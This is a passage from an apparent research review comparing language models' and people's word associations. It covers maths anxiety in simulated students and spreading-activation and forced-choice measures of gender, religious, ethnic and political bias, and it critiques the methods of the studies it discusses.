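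Everyone rated on a questionnaire how anxious they would feel in 23 situations, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Some situations involve being tested, such as taking a maths exam. Others involve everyday tasks, such as adding up change, or passive observation, such as watching a teacher write equations on the board.

The researchers then built a separate network for each participant and tried to predict the questionnaire scores from it. They used the ratings of *math* and *anxiety* and the number of words linked to *anxiety*, and in some cases the number linked to *math*. The table shows how much of the variation in scores these features explained.

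| Type of anxiety | Students, first sample | Students, second sample | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being tested | 19.9% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Everyday tasks | 19.2% | 27.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Passive observation | 18.5% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| Total score | 23.8% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |

The features explained 13.1% to 40.5% of the variation among real students, 1.0% to 2.9% for GPT-3.5 and 2.0% to 15.4% for GPT-4o. Small samples exaggerate such figures. Three features unrelated to anxiety would still explain, on average, about 5% of the variation among 57 people and about 1% among 300. Allowing for this, the features explained much more of the variation in total score among students than for either model, but for passive observation they explained at least as much for GPT-4o as for the second sample of students.

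Among real students, the number of words linked to *anxiety* was the most reliable predictor. A student who gives three responses to *anxiety* has three links from that cue, and any others come from cues that the student answered with *anxiety*, such as *exam*. The number of links therefore largely measures how many other things bring anxiety to mind, so it is not surprising that anxious students have more. The students' ratings of *math* significantly predicted only anxiety about being tested, and only in the second sample.

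### A group's tone without the individual link

A model can match the average tone of a group's associations without matching this link between each person's associations and anxiety. The invented table below gives four students' anxiety scores and how many of the three words each student gives for *math* are negative.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
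| Anxiety score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Negative words, real students | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Negative words, simulated students | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The real and simulated students have the same average score and the same average number of negative words. These two measures are perfectly correlated among the real students but uncorrelated among the simulated ones. Researchers would conclude that the simulation worked if they pooled each group's answers into one network, but that it failed if they studied individuals.

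Ciringione and colleagues' personas make this outcome likely because they described each student's background but not their level of anxiety. A model that has learned from text that many students fear mathematics can apply this to every persona, since nothing in the profiles indicates which students should be calm. The personas' questionnaire answers and associations could then vary separately. Adding an anxiety level to each profile would be a simple test of this explanation.

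Ciringione and colleagues favour a different explanation, that language models lack the emotional experience that ties anxiety to memory in people. Their data don't settle the matter, because the simulated students also differed very little from one another. The number of words linked to *anxiety* had standard deviations of 1.91 and 2.89 in the two human student samples, but only 0.54 for GPT-4o. If everyone has about the same number of links, that number can't explain much of the variation in anxiety, however strong the underlying relationship is.

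The published correlations and standard deviations allow a fairer comparison, the number of points by which the total anxiety score rises with each extra link:

points per link = correlation × standard deviation of scores ÷ standard deviation of links

| | Correlation | SD of scores | SD of links | Points per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first sample | 0.42 | 13.19 | 1.91 | 2.9 |
| Students, second sample | 0.58 | 16.79 | 2.89 | 3.4 |
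| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 8.90 | 0.54 | 2.1 |

By this measure, GPT-4o's simulated students are fairly close to the real ones, although the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is wide (roughly 0.3 to 4 points). Much of the difference in explained variation may therefore come from GPT-4o's lack of variety rather than from the absence of a link between anxiety and associations. This explanation does not apply to GPT-3.5, for which the number of links to *anxiety* did not predict the scores at all.

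### When simulated students like mathematics

The simulated students also differed from the real ones when grouped by anxiety. Ciringione and colleagues split the first student sample and each set of simulated students at the median anxiety score and built a network for each half. Both halves of the student sample rated *math* negatively and linked it mainly to negative or neutral words. Among GPT-4o's simulated students, the high-anxiety group rated it negatively and the low-anxiety group rated it positively. Both of GPT-3.5's groups rated it positively.

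GPT-3.5's simulated students all liked *math*, but their questionnaire answers gave them the highest average anxiety score, 74 on a scale from 23 to 115. The average was 62 for GPT-4o's students and about 50 for the real students. This contradiction is stronger evidence than the regressions that the link between attitude and anxiety is broken in the simulated students, because it doesn't depend on how much those students vary.

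The result also conflicts with the 2023 study, in which GPT-3.5 rated *math* negatively. The two studies used different versions of the model, different languages and different cues. The later cue list included *anxiety* and *psychopathology*, which could make *math* look good by comparison, but the real students had the same list and still rated *math* negatively. The persona may matter more. GPT-3.5 responded to *math* with terms such as *number theory* and *differential geometry*, while none of the psychology students gave anything so advanced. The request for "original, creative" answers may have steered it away from stock answers such as *boring* and *difficult*, which helped make the 2023 frames negative.

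People and models agreed on some other cues. All the groups associated *statistics* with mostly negative or neutral words and rated *anxiety* negatively. But the real students linked *anxiety* to situations such as exams, while GPT-3.5 mostly gave symptoms such as *tension* and *nervousness*. GPT-4o gave some of both.

### Follow-ups with a newer model

Gariboldi and colleagues repeated the group comparison with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The human data included 316 psychology students, 62 high-school students from northern Italy and 10 physics students, and the researchers simulated an equal number of each. This model came closer to the human results for school subjects than GPT-3.5 had. For both real and simulated psychology students, the words around *mathematics* and *statistics* were mostly negative and those around *science* mostly positive. In both the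 human and the simulated data, high-school students with high anxiety framed *mathematics* more negatively than those with low anxiety.

The simulated data matched the human data less closely for the people who teach these subjects. Real psychology students framed both *teacher* and *professor* negatively, linking them to exams and mathematics, while simulated students framed *teacher* positively and *professor* neutrally. Real high-school students with anxiety framed *physics* negatively, but their simulated counterparts framed it positively. Every human group also linked *scientist* to *crazy*. The simulated students never produced this stereotype, although GPT-3 had given similar associations in 2023.

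The researchers also measured how closely each group connected mathematics with anxiety. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of words linked to both concepts divided by the number linked to at least one, which ranges from 0 for frames that share no words to 1 for identical frames. The similarity between *mathematics* and *anxiety* was 0.13 among psychology students with high anxiety, between 0.02 and 0.04 among real students with low anxiety, and below 0.02 in the simulations. *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT* (Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the same data, reports that the overlap between *anxiety* and *exam* was three times as large in real students as in simulated ones.

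Franchino and colleagues built all the networks in the same way, so they argue that such differences reflect how people and models organize concepts. But the cues also differed. The simulated students all had one list of 40 cues, which only 70 of the 316 psychology students had. Most of the others had lists that included either *stress*, *boredom* and *frustration* or *fear*, *panic* and *failure*. The model received none of these six cues.

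These extra cues can create overlap. If one student responds to the cue *stress* with *anxiety* and another responds with *mathematics*, *stress* is linked to both concepts. The model could produce the same overlap only by giving *stress* as a response to both. The cue lists are a less likely explanation for the gap between real students with high and low anxiety, who came from the same classes and answered a similar mix of lists. The data are public, so anyone could check the human–model gap by comparing the simulated students with only the 70 real students who had the same cues.

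The missing cues also undermine the results for *school*, which was not on the model's cue list either. In the simulated networks of high-school and psychology students, *school* was linked to one to three other words, compared with about 160 in each half of the psychology sample. Gariboldi and colleagues describe the simulated frames for *school* as very similar to the human ones, but three words are too few to support that conclusion. The best evidence on how models frame *school* is still the 2023 study, which used it as a cue.

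All the human comparisons come from narrow groups. The psychology students attended one university and volunteered through social media or word of mouth, and people who choose psychology may like mathematics less than other students. The high-school data from 2019 cover three schools. These samples don't show how people in general feel about mathematics, whereas the models learned from text by people of many ages, countries and professions. No published study appears to have used this method on a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models have GPT-4's mild associations with *math* or its predecessors' negative ones.

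## Emotional associations with social groups

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, October 2025) reports the largest comparison of social groups. It compares people with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku on gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and US political party. Studies of emotional words and school subjects mostly score direct replies to a cue, but this one also includes words that a group's name leads to indirectly, through chains of associations. It uses four networks, one for people and one for each model, built from the human Small World of Words norms and the LLM World of Words.

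Gender stereotypes were strongest in the human network. The word *african* had less pleasant associations than other ethnic labels in all four networks, but human and model associations differed for religion, sexual orientation and political party. The party result depends heavily on one step in the calculation.

### Spreading activation

The method is based on spreading activation, a theory of memory from the 1970s. According to the theory, when a person reads a word, it becomes active in memory and passes some of its activation to related words, which then do the same. Siew (2019) implemented this idea in *spreadr*, a program that runs on any network of words.

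The user gives one word a quantity of activation. At each step, every active word keeps a fixed share, which Abramski and colleagues set at half, and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. So the amount that word A passes to word B is

amount passed = ½ × A's activation × (weight of the link between A and B ÷ total weight of A's links)

A word's new activation is the half it kept plus everything its neighbours passed to it.

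In an invented network of four words, *woman* links to *mother* with weight 30 and to *nurse* with weight 10, and *nurse* links to *hospital* with weight 30. *Woman* starts with 80 units.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *woman* | 80 | 40 | 36.25 | 22.9 |
| *mother* | 0 | 30 | 30 | 17.1 |
| *nurse* | 0 | 10 | 10 | 22.9 |
| *hospital* | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 17.1 |

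In the first step, *woman* keeps 40 units and passes on 40. Three quarters of its link weight goes to *mother*, so *mother* receives 30 and *nurse* receives 10. In the second step, *woman* keeps 20 and passes 15 to *mother* and 5 to *nurse*. *Mother* keeps 15 and returns 15 to *woman*, its only neighbour. *Nurse* keeps 5, returns 1.25 to *woman* and sends 3.75 to *hospital*, which is now active although it has no direct link to *woman*.

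The last column shows each word's activation after the process has run for a long time. By then, activation is proportional to the total weight of the word's links and no longer depends on the starting word, so starting from *hospital* would give the same four numbers. *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026), which uses similar software, treats such long-run levels as a measure of how central each word is to the network.

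Abramski and colleagues let activation spread for twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest path between the two words that are furthest apart. By then, part of a word's activation reflects its general popularity. To remove that part, they normalized the results. They made a table with a row for every word in the network and a column for every starting word, then divided each column and each row by a measure of its overall size. The normalized values show whether a word received more activation from one starting word than from another.

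### The check against reaction times

People recognize a word faster after seeing a related one, an effect called semantic priming. In the usual experiment, participants see a word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and decide as quickly as possible whether the target is a real word. They recognize *nurse* faster after *doctor* than after *doctrine*. If spreading activation simulates this process, participants should respond faster to targets that receive more activation from the prime.

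Siew tested this with the South Florida association norms and 100 randomly chosen targets, each paired with a related and an unrelated prime. More activation went with faster reactions, but the correlation was modest, between −0.25 and −0.27 depending on how much activation each word kept.

Abramski and colleagues ran a similar check with 50 targets on the human and model networks. All the reaction times came from people.

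| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, related against unrelated primes | 0.870 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Correlation of activation with reaction time | −0.626 | −0.615 | −0.614 | −0.662 |

The effect size comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired values by size and tests whether positive or negative differences dominate. With 50 pairs, the maximum effect size is about 0.87, reached when every pair differs in the expected direction. The effect sizes for all four networks were at or near this maximum, and the model networks predicted human reaction times about as well as the human network did.

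These correlations are more than twice as large as Siew's, and the choice of targets may be one reason. A December 2024 preprint lists all the targets, almost exactly in order from the largest priming effect to the smallest, and even the smallest is 0.68 standard units of reaction time. Abramski and colleagues therefore seem to have picked targets with unusually strong priming. Their networks were also larger than Siew's and had weighted links, which may have raised the correlations too.

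The check shows that the method can distinguish a related pair of words, such as *reef* and *coral*, from an unrelated pair, such as *snob* and *coral*. Comparing social groups requires much finer distinctions, because *christian* and *muslim* are both closely related to words such as *faith* and *prayer*. No one has checked whether such small differences in activation correspond to anything in human behaviour.

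### Gender stereotypes

For gender, Abramski and colleagues used five pairs of starting words: *woman* and *man*, *female* and *male*, *girl* and *boy*, *mother* and *father*, and *feminine* and *masculine*. The targets, taken from research on gendered wording in job advertisements, were 25 adjectives stereotypically linked to women, such as *gentle*, *emotional* and *nagging*, and 25 linked to men, such as *dominant*, *logical* and *reckless*.

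For each adjective and each pair, the researchers subtracted one activation level from the other. A female-related adjective counts as stereotyped if it receives more activation from *woman* than from *man*. Twenty-five adjectives and five pairs give 125 differences for each gender. The 2025 paper shows the effect sizes in charts, but the 2024 preprint gives numbers for the same words and settings. Positive values in the table mean the associations fit the stereotype.

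| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-related adjectives | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Male-related adjectives | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

People had the strongest stereotypes overall, and only their stereotypes were equally strong for both genders. Llama 3 matched people on the male-related adjectives but showed very little stereotyping on the female-related ones. Haiku came close to people on the female-related adjectives, and Mistral was well below people on both.

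"Strongest" here means most consistent. The test uses ranks, so multiplying every difference by ten would not change the effect size. A network with tiny differences that nearly all fit the stereotype would therefore score higher than one with large differences that often don't. The 125 differences are also less informative than 125 independent observations, since each adjective appears five times.

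*Masculine* was strongly associated with many of the male-related adjectives in every network, while *father* was only weakly associated with many of them. *Mother* and *nurturing* were strongly associated in every network. In Haiku's network, contrary to the stereotype, *courageous* was much closer to *female* than to *male*.

What the test measures is related to emotional tone, although the test was not designed to measure tone itself. Most of the female-related adjectives are pleasant (*kind*, *honest*, *warm*), while the male-related ones include *greedy*, *hostile* and *aggressive*. A network with strong stereotypes of this kind could therefore associate women with pleasant traits and still be a cause for concern.

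The result conflicts with the common view that language models exaggerate human biases. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue for this view in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, and add that many of these biases grow with each new generation. But their evidence comes largely from models' judgements and decisions, such as assigning lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English. Weak stereotypes in a model's word associations don't rule out strong ones in its decisions, and the three models in the network study are too old to be evidence about recent generations.

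### The disputed paths

Abramski and colleagues also traced the shortest routes between some of the words in the human network and in Haiku's. Routes that fit the stereotype, such as *feminine* to *compassionate*, tended to be shorter than routes that went against it, such as *feminine* to *forceful*. In the human network, but not in Haiku's, the routes that went against the stereotype passed through many words related to sex.

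The researchers then coloured the words on each route by their valence. In the human network, the route from *feminine* to *forceful* had more unpleasant than pleasant words, while the route from *masculine* to *compassionate* had more pleasant than unpleasant words. The researchers suggest that people may judge women who break with the stereotype more harshly than men who do.

The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about Haiku. According to the results, Haiku resembled people in having more unpleasant words between *feminine* and *forceful* than between *masculine* and *compassionate*. According to the discussion, the unpleasant words appeared in the human network but not in Haiku's. The researchers call this a crucial distinction and conclude from it that human biases have an emotional side, whereas the biases of language models are mostly statistical.

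The diagram of Haiku's routes includes *sissy*, *bitchy*, *pushy* and *weak*, which fits the results section better. If the results section is right, this part of the study does not support the claim that only human stereotypes are emotional. Whichever version is correct, the evidence comes from only two pairs of words and one model.

### Measuring how pleasant a group's associations are

For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, Abramski and colleagues looked at every word in each network that had a valence rating, instead of choosing target words. The ratings came from the first version of Mohammad's lexicon, which scores words from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). They used the same human ratings for all four networks.

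They then fitted a regression for each group's name:

valence of a word = constant + *b* × activation the word received from the group's name

The coefficient *b* is positive if activation from the group's name collects on pleasant words and negative if it collects on unpleasant ones. An invented example with four words shows the calculation.

| | Valence | Activation from group A | Activation from group B |
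|---|---|---|---|
| *kindness* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *music* | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *debt* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *war* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Coefficient *b* | | +2 | −2 |

For group A, valence rises by 0.2 for each extra 0.1 of activation. For group B, it falls by the same amount.

The researchers measured how unequal the groups are by putting all the names for one social category into a single regression and using a Wald test to check whether the coefficients could all be equal. A large effect size means some groups have clearly more pleasant associations than others.

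Unlike the mean response valence of a cue, a group's coefficient includes thousands of words that nobody gave in reply to the group's name, and it counts each word once, however rare it is. Because the researchers normalized each word's activation across the starting words, the coefficient also depends partly on which other groups they included. A negative value for *muslim* means that its associations are less pleasant than those of the other groups, though they may still be pleasant on average.

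### Religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation

The table summarizes the directions that Abramski and colleagues report.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | *buddhist* and *christian* positive, *jewish* neutral, *muslim* and *atheist* negative | *muslim* more positive and *buddhist* less positive than for people; *muslim* above *christian* in Mistral and Llama 3 |
| Ethnicity | *european* highest, *african* far below the rest | *african* low in all three; *european* not the highest |
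| Sexual orientation | almost no difference | clear differences in all three; in Llama 3, *gay* and *lesbian* positive, *bisexual* negative |

On religion, the models' emotional associations with different groups were more unequal than people's, and Mistral and Llama 3 ranked *christian* and *muslim* in the opposite order from people. On ethnicity, people's associations were at least as unequal as the models'. On sexual orientation, the models' associations were unequal, while people's were nearly equal.

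Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for some human biases when training the models. That would fit the results for *muslim*, *gay* and *lesbian*. It doesn't explain why *african* stayed low in all three models, unless the developers focused less on that bias or found it harder to remove.

The researchers interpret the human result for *european* and *african* as favouritism towards the respondents' own group. This may be partly right, but an unpleasant association can also reflect knowledge instead of dislike, as with *poison* for *chemistry*. Someone who answers *african* with *slavery* or *famine* is naming something terrible that happened to Africans, yet the method counts the answer the same way as an insult. Sorting the unpleasant words closest to *african* into contempt for the group and knowledge of its suffering would show which contributes more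 to the result.

The Wald test shows that the five religious labels are not all equal, but it does not show that the gap between *muslim* and *christian* in a particular model is larger than chance would produce. The regression also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats every word in the network as separate evidence even though activation flows between neighbouring words, which tend to have a similar tone.

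### Words with several meanings

An association network has one node per word, even if the word has several meanings. Abramski and colleagues point this out for *black* and *white*, which are colours as well as racial labels, and this may be why they compared *european* and *african* instead. But *straight*, one of their four labels for sexual orientation, has the same problem, and their priming check uses it as the related prime for *narrow*.

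If most people who saw *straight* thought of lines and roads, its associations are weak evidence of how they felt about heterosexual people. *Gay* has an older meaning, "cheerful", which could make its associations more pleasant in any network. These other senses may partly explain why people's associations showed almost no difference by sexual orientation. The models' differences could have a similar cause, if the models favoured different senses from people. *Heterosexual* would be a better label than *straight*, if it appears in all four networks.

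Other labels are ambiguous in milder ways. *African* is associated with *elephant* and *european* with *union*, neither of which is about ethnicity. *Indigenous* can describe plants, and a *republican* may be someone who opposes monarchy, not a member of the US party.

Abramski and colleagues also warn that the human network, built mostly from native English speakers' responses, reflects a Western view of the world. A network built from Nigerian or Indonesian responses might rank *african* and *muslim* differently, so whether a model "reverses" the human order depends on which humans it is compared with.

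### Political parties and eight emotions

For the two US parties, Abramski and colleagues measured eight emotions instead of overall pleasantness: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The list comes from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who considered these emotions basic and arranged them in opposing pairs, such as joy and sadness. For each emotion, the researchers used an emotion lexicon to select nearly 1,000 words that people associate with it. They subtracted the activation each word received from *republican* from what it received from *democrat*, then applied the same signed-rank test as for gender. A positive effect size for fear means that fear words are more strongly associated with *democrat*.

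In the human network, anger, disgust, fear and sadness were closer to *republican*, while joy and trust were closer to *democrat*. In Llama 3's network, the associations ran in the opposite direction for all eight emotions. In Mistral's, all eight were closer to *republican*, though some differences were not statistically significant. Haiku was the most neutral. Among the four negative emotions, only fear differed significantly, and it was closer to *republican*. Trust was closer to *republican* in all three models.

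These results hold for only one way of normalizing the activation levels. The L1 method divides each value in a column by the sum of the column's values, and the L2 method divides it by the square root of the sum of their squares. The next table uses invented numbers, with 100 units of activation spread from each party's name over three words. The normalized values are listed in the order *democrat*, *republican*.

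| | From *democrat* | From *republican* | After L1 | After L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vote* | 60 | 50 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| *hope* | 20 | 19 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| *anger* | 20 | 31 | 0.20, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.50 |

With L1, *hope* is closer to *democrat* and *anger* to *republican*, but with L2 both are closer to *republican*. L2 squares the values, which gives large ones more weight, so the activation from *democrat*, which is concentrated on *vote*, is divided by a larger number (66 against 62). This lowers all the values for *democrat* enough to make *hope* closer to *republican*.

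Similarly, in the real data, all eight emotions leaned the same way within each network with L2. In the human network, they all leaned towards *republican*, even trust. Abramski and colleagues considered this odd because, under Plutchik's theory, opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. They chose L1 for the emotion analysis because its results were closer to the theory.

Choosing a method by its results weakens those results as evidence. If the researchers would have rejected a method that didn't produce the human pattern of negative emotions for one party and positive emotions for the other, that pattern can't count as a discovery. The theory is also of doubtful relevance here, because it concerns emotions within a person, whereas the network pools responses from many people with different politics. If Republicans provoke more feeling of every kind, joy words and sadness words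 could both be closer to *republican*, as the researchers found for Mistral even with L1.

The paper leaves out a better argument for L1. If no activation decays, spreading only moves activation around, so every column has the same sum and dividing by it does not change the comparison between the two parties. L2 also corrects for how concentrated the activation is. Concentration has nothing to do with emotion, and correcting for it can push most words towards the same party. On this reasoning, the L1 results are more meaningful, but they would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen L1 beforehand. For gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they used L2 and report that L1 gave the same patterns.

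The meaning of "trust" is also uncertain. The test measures how close *republican* is to words that people connect with trust, which is not the same as trusting Republicans. Many of these words could be about institutions or religion. The results for the four negative emotions also overlap, since a word like *murder* can be on the lists for anger, fear and sadness at once. The human responses date from 2011 to 2018, so they reflect the parties of that period.

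### Descriptions of 87 groups

The network method compares groups with one another, so it can't show whether a model's associations with social groups are more pleasant overall than people's. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) addressed that question more directly in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*. They asked three models for 50 characteristics associated with each of 87 social categories, including genders, races and occupations, and compared the answers with data from earlier studies in which people described such categories in their own words.

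The models were ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3, which had no chatbot training. All are now long out of date. Average valence was 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral, where 0 is neutral. Llama 3's average of −0.03 was not significantly different from neutral. The two chatbots' descriptions were more positive than people's, while Llama 3's were closer to the human data.

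Nicolas and Caliskan also sorted the characteristics by subject and scored each from −1 (low) to 1 (high). *Dishonest*, for example, is low in morality. The table shows the averages for four subjects.

| | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
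| Health | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

People described the average group as slightly immoral and unsociable, while both chatbots described it as moral and sociable. Health scores, however, were low for both people and chatbots, perhaps because they seldom mention a group's health unless it is poor.

Asking for 50 characteristics is less spontaneous than free association, and it gives a chatbot more opportunity to adjust its answers. The question is openly about a group, which cues a chatbot trained to be polite to answer politely. The request for three quick words in the LLM World of Words gives fewer such cues. The two studies also measure different things. A chatbot could describe every group more kindly than people do and still rank the groups in the same order, and *african* could come last in a list where every score is pleasant.

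### Free associations, definitions and categories

Free associations are supposed to capture quick, unreflective thought, which psychologists often call System 1. System 2 is slower and more deliberate, and can overrule a first impression. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (April 2026) asked whether gender stereotypes are weaker in the knowledge that deliberate thought draws on, and whether the answer is the same for people and language models.

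The researchers built three networks each for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from the same cues. The free-association networks represent System 1 and come from the 2025 study. The other two networks represent System 2. One links each cue to the words in its definition, so that *doctor* leads to *person*, *licensed*, *practice* and *medicine*. The other links each cue to its synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms, so that *doctor* leads to *physician*, *medical professional* and *neurologist*. The human definitions and category relations come from the electronic dictionary WordNet. The researchers asked each model for the senses of each cue, then for a definition and a list of relations for each sense.

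| | WordNet | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions: words | 16,200 | 16,806 | 18,526 |
| Definitions: links | 83,971 | 153,771 | 214,172 |
| Category relations: words | 34,211 | 26,451 | 27,676 |
| Category relations: links | 94,541 | 236,931 | 110,430 |

The researchers first tested whether the three networks hold different information. Their method merges the two most similar networks, measures how much distinct structure remains, and keeps whichever arrangement scores highest. The best arrangement kept all three networks separate for the human data, but merged free associations with category relations for both models.

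One reason is that the models often gave associations when asked for category relations. *Chair* has no antonym, but the models tended to give a word like *table* instead of leaving the answer blank. This helps explain why Mistral's category network has two and a half times as many links as WordNet's. It explains less about Llama 3, whose category network still merged with its free associations despite being only slightly denser than WordNet's. Small models may also follow a long series of instructions poorly, in which case the overlap would reflect the task more than how their knowledge is organized.

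The researchers then used spreading activation to measure gender stereotypes in every network, with the same five pairs of starting words and a longer list of 172 targets. Half the targets were stereotypically female and half stereotypically male, and they covered four topics: personality traits, home and career, art and science, and professions.

In the human data, stereotypes were strongest in free associations for all four topics and much weaker in definitions and category relations. The models showed no such pattern. The strength and even the direction of the effect varied by topic within the same network, and each model's three networks differed less from one another overall than the human networks did. Abramski and colleagues conclude that the structure of knowledge helps regulate bias in people but not in these models.

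The figure for the human category network is low mainly because the network leans towards men throughout. Male-related words were closer to the male starting words, as the stereotype predicts, but so were female-related words such as *nurse* and *laundry*. These two results have opposite signs on the researchers' scale, so they partly cancel out when averaged. Most people would call this lean towards men a different bias rather than a smaller one. The researchers suspect that it arises because *man* picks up links from its old sense of "humankind".

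Llama 3's definitions show a similar lean. Female and male professions were both closer to the female starting words, which fits the stereotype only for the female professions. Both sets of traits were closer to the male words. The paper's discussion section reverses these results, with professions leaning male and traits leaning female. The broader point still holds, because Llama 3's associations in this network followed the topic more than the individual word.

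A more serious difficulty is that the human data come from different sources. The free associations are the quick responses of tens of thousands of volunteers, while WordNet is a reference work whose editors had good reason to leave stereotypes out. The drop in stereotyping between the two may therefore reflect how dictionary editors write, rather than a difference between ordinary people's deliberate knowledge and their first thoughts. Each model, by contrast, produced all three of its networks itself, without editors. To find out whether people and models differ in this respect, researchers would need definitions and category relations from ordinary people, ideally the same people who gave the free associations.

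## Why the emotional tone of models' associations differs from people's

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gap between models' associations and people's: models learn from text, developers then post-train them, some models reason before they answer, and no model has personal memories to draw on. People's greater use of antonyms and models' repetition of popular answers may also contribute. Rodriguez and colleagues could not bring this repetition to human levels by changing the temperature. The table shows what each of the first four causes predicts.

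| Proposed cause | Amplification | Reversal | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Yes, if text is more emotional than people's own associations | Only if writers' views differ from the respondents' | No |
| Post-training | Possible | Yes, if developers over-correct a bias | Yes, if training favours mild or uniform answers |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Possible for social groups | Yes for social groups |
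| No personal experience | Yes, if mild personal responses are missing | No | Yes, as lower variety |

Most of the models in the comparisons with people answered without reasoning first, so reasoning cannot explain those results. Researchers can still use reasoning as a test by switching it on and seeing which associations change.

### Semantic prosody

People rate the word *cause* as neutral, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but the nouns that most often follow it in English include *death*, *problems*, *damage*, *pain* and *cancer*. They rate *restore* only slightly above neutral, at 5.9, but it usually comes before pleasant words such as *confidence*, *health*, *faith* and *peace*. Linguists say that a neutral word has negative semantic prosody if it mostly appears with unpleasant words, and positive semantic prosody if it mostly appears with pleasant ones.

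Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, tested whether people associate a verb with the emotional tone of the words it usually appears with. They chose four verbs with positive prosody (*gain*, *guarantee*, *restore* and *provide*) and four with negative prosody (*cause*, *commit*, *ease* and *peddle*). *Ease* is in the negative group because the things people ease are usually unpleasant. In the first experiment, 78 students briefly saw a verb and then judged whether a noun was positive or negative. They judged the noun faster when its tone matched the verb's prosody. Verbs with the same ratings that didn't appear mainly with positive or mainly with negative words had no such effect. A second experiment, with pictures instead of nouns, gave the same result.

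A language model learns from text full of such pairings, so it should absorb semantic prosody. It may answer *cause* with *death* even though it rates *cause* as neutral. But people absorb semantic prosody too, so it better explains the similarities between models and people than the differences.

Text could still produce amplification if models rely more than people do on which words occur together. Mistral tends to answer with words that accompany the cue, which fits this idea. Writing may also over-represent strong feelings, since a person who feels nothing in particular about mathematics has little reason to write about it. Researchers could test both ideas by checking whether amplification is greatest for cues whose neighboring words in text are the most emotional. Flattening is harder to explain this way, because the training text contains the unusual associations of many writers.

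### Forced choices between social groups

Researchers have tested the idea that models inherit associations from text more on social groups than on ordinary words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave models a list of words and two names or labels, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and told them to write one of the two after each word. The task is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Unlike free association, it doesn't let the model choose its own responses.

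The score compares the model's choices with a stereotype:

score = share of first category's words given to the stereotypical group + share of second category's words given to the other group − 1

In one run, GPT-4 sorted seven science subjects and seven arts and humanities subjects between *boy* and *girl*.

| | *boy* | *girl* |
|---|---|---|
| Science subjects | 5 | 2 |
| Arts and humanities subjects | 2 | 5 |

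The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even split would give 0, a complete match with the stereotype 1, and a complete reversal −1. When one name receives more words than the other, the score depends on which totals are used as denominators. Suppose *Julia* gets three of seven wedding words and *Ben* gets six of seven office words. In their worked example, Bai and colleagues divide by the number of words in each category, which gives 0.29, but their printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35.

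Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. The bias was strongest for race, and larger models tended to be more biased. GPT-4 sometimes gave all eight unpleasant words in a list to *black* and all eight pleasant words to *white*, a score of 1. Yet it did well on tests that asked about prejudice more openly. When a question about a social group lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly reports that the models tested showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with *transgender* and positive ones with *cisgender*.

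Another result more directly supports the idea that models inherit bias from text. Bai and colleagues also measured bias in OpenAI's embedding models, which turn words into lists of numbers that reflect how people use them in text. Across stereotypes, this bias had a correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4's scores. The researchers used these models because GPT-4's own embeddings are not public.

These scores show the direction of a model's associations but not whether they are stronger than people's. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the models' scores with human scores, which are based on reaction times. The forced choice may also exaggerate weak associations. A model has to write *black* or *white* after *tragic* even if it would never give either word in free association, and its first few choices may set a pattern for the rest of the list.

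### From associations to decisions

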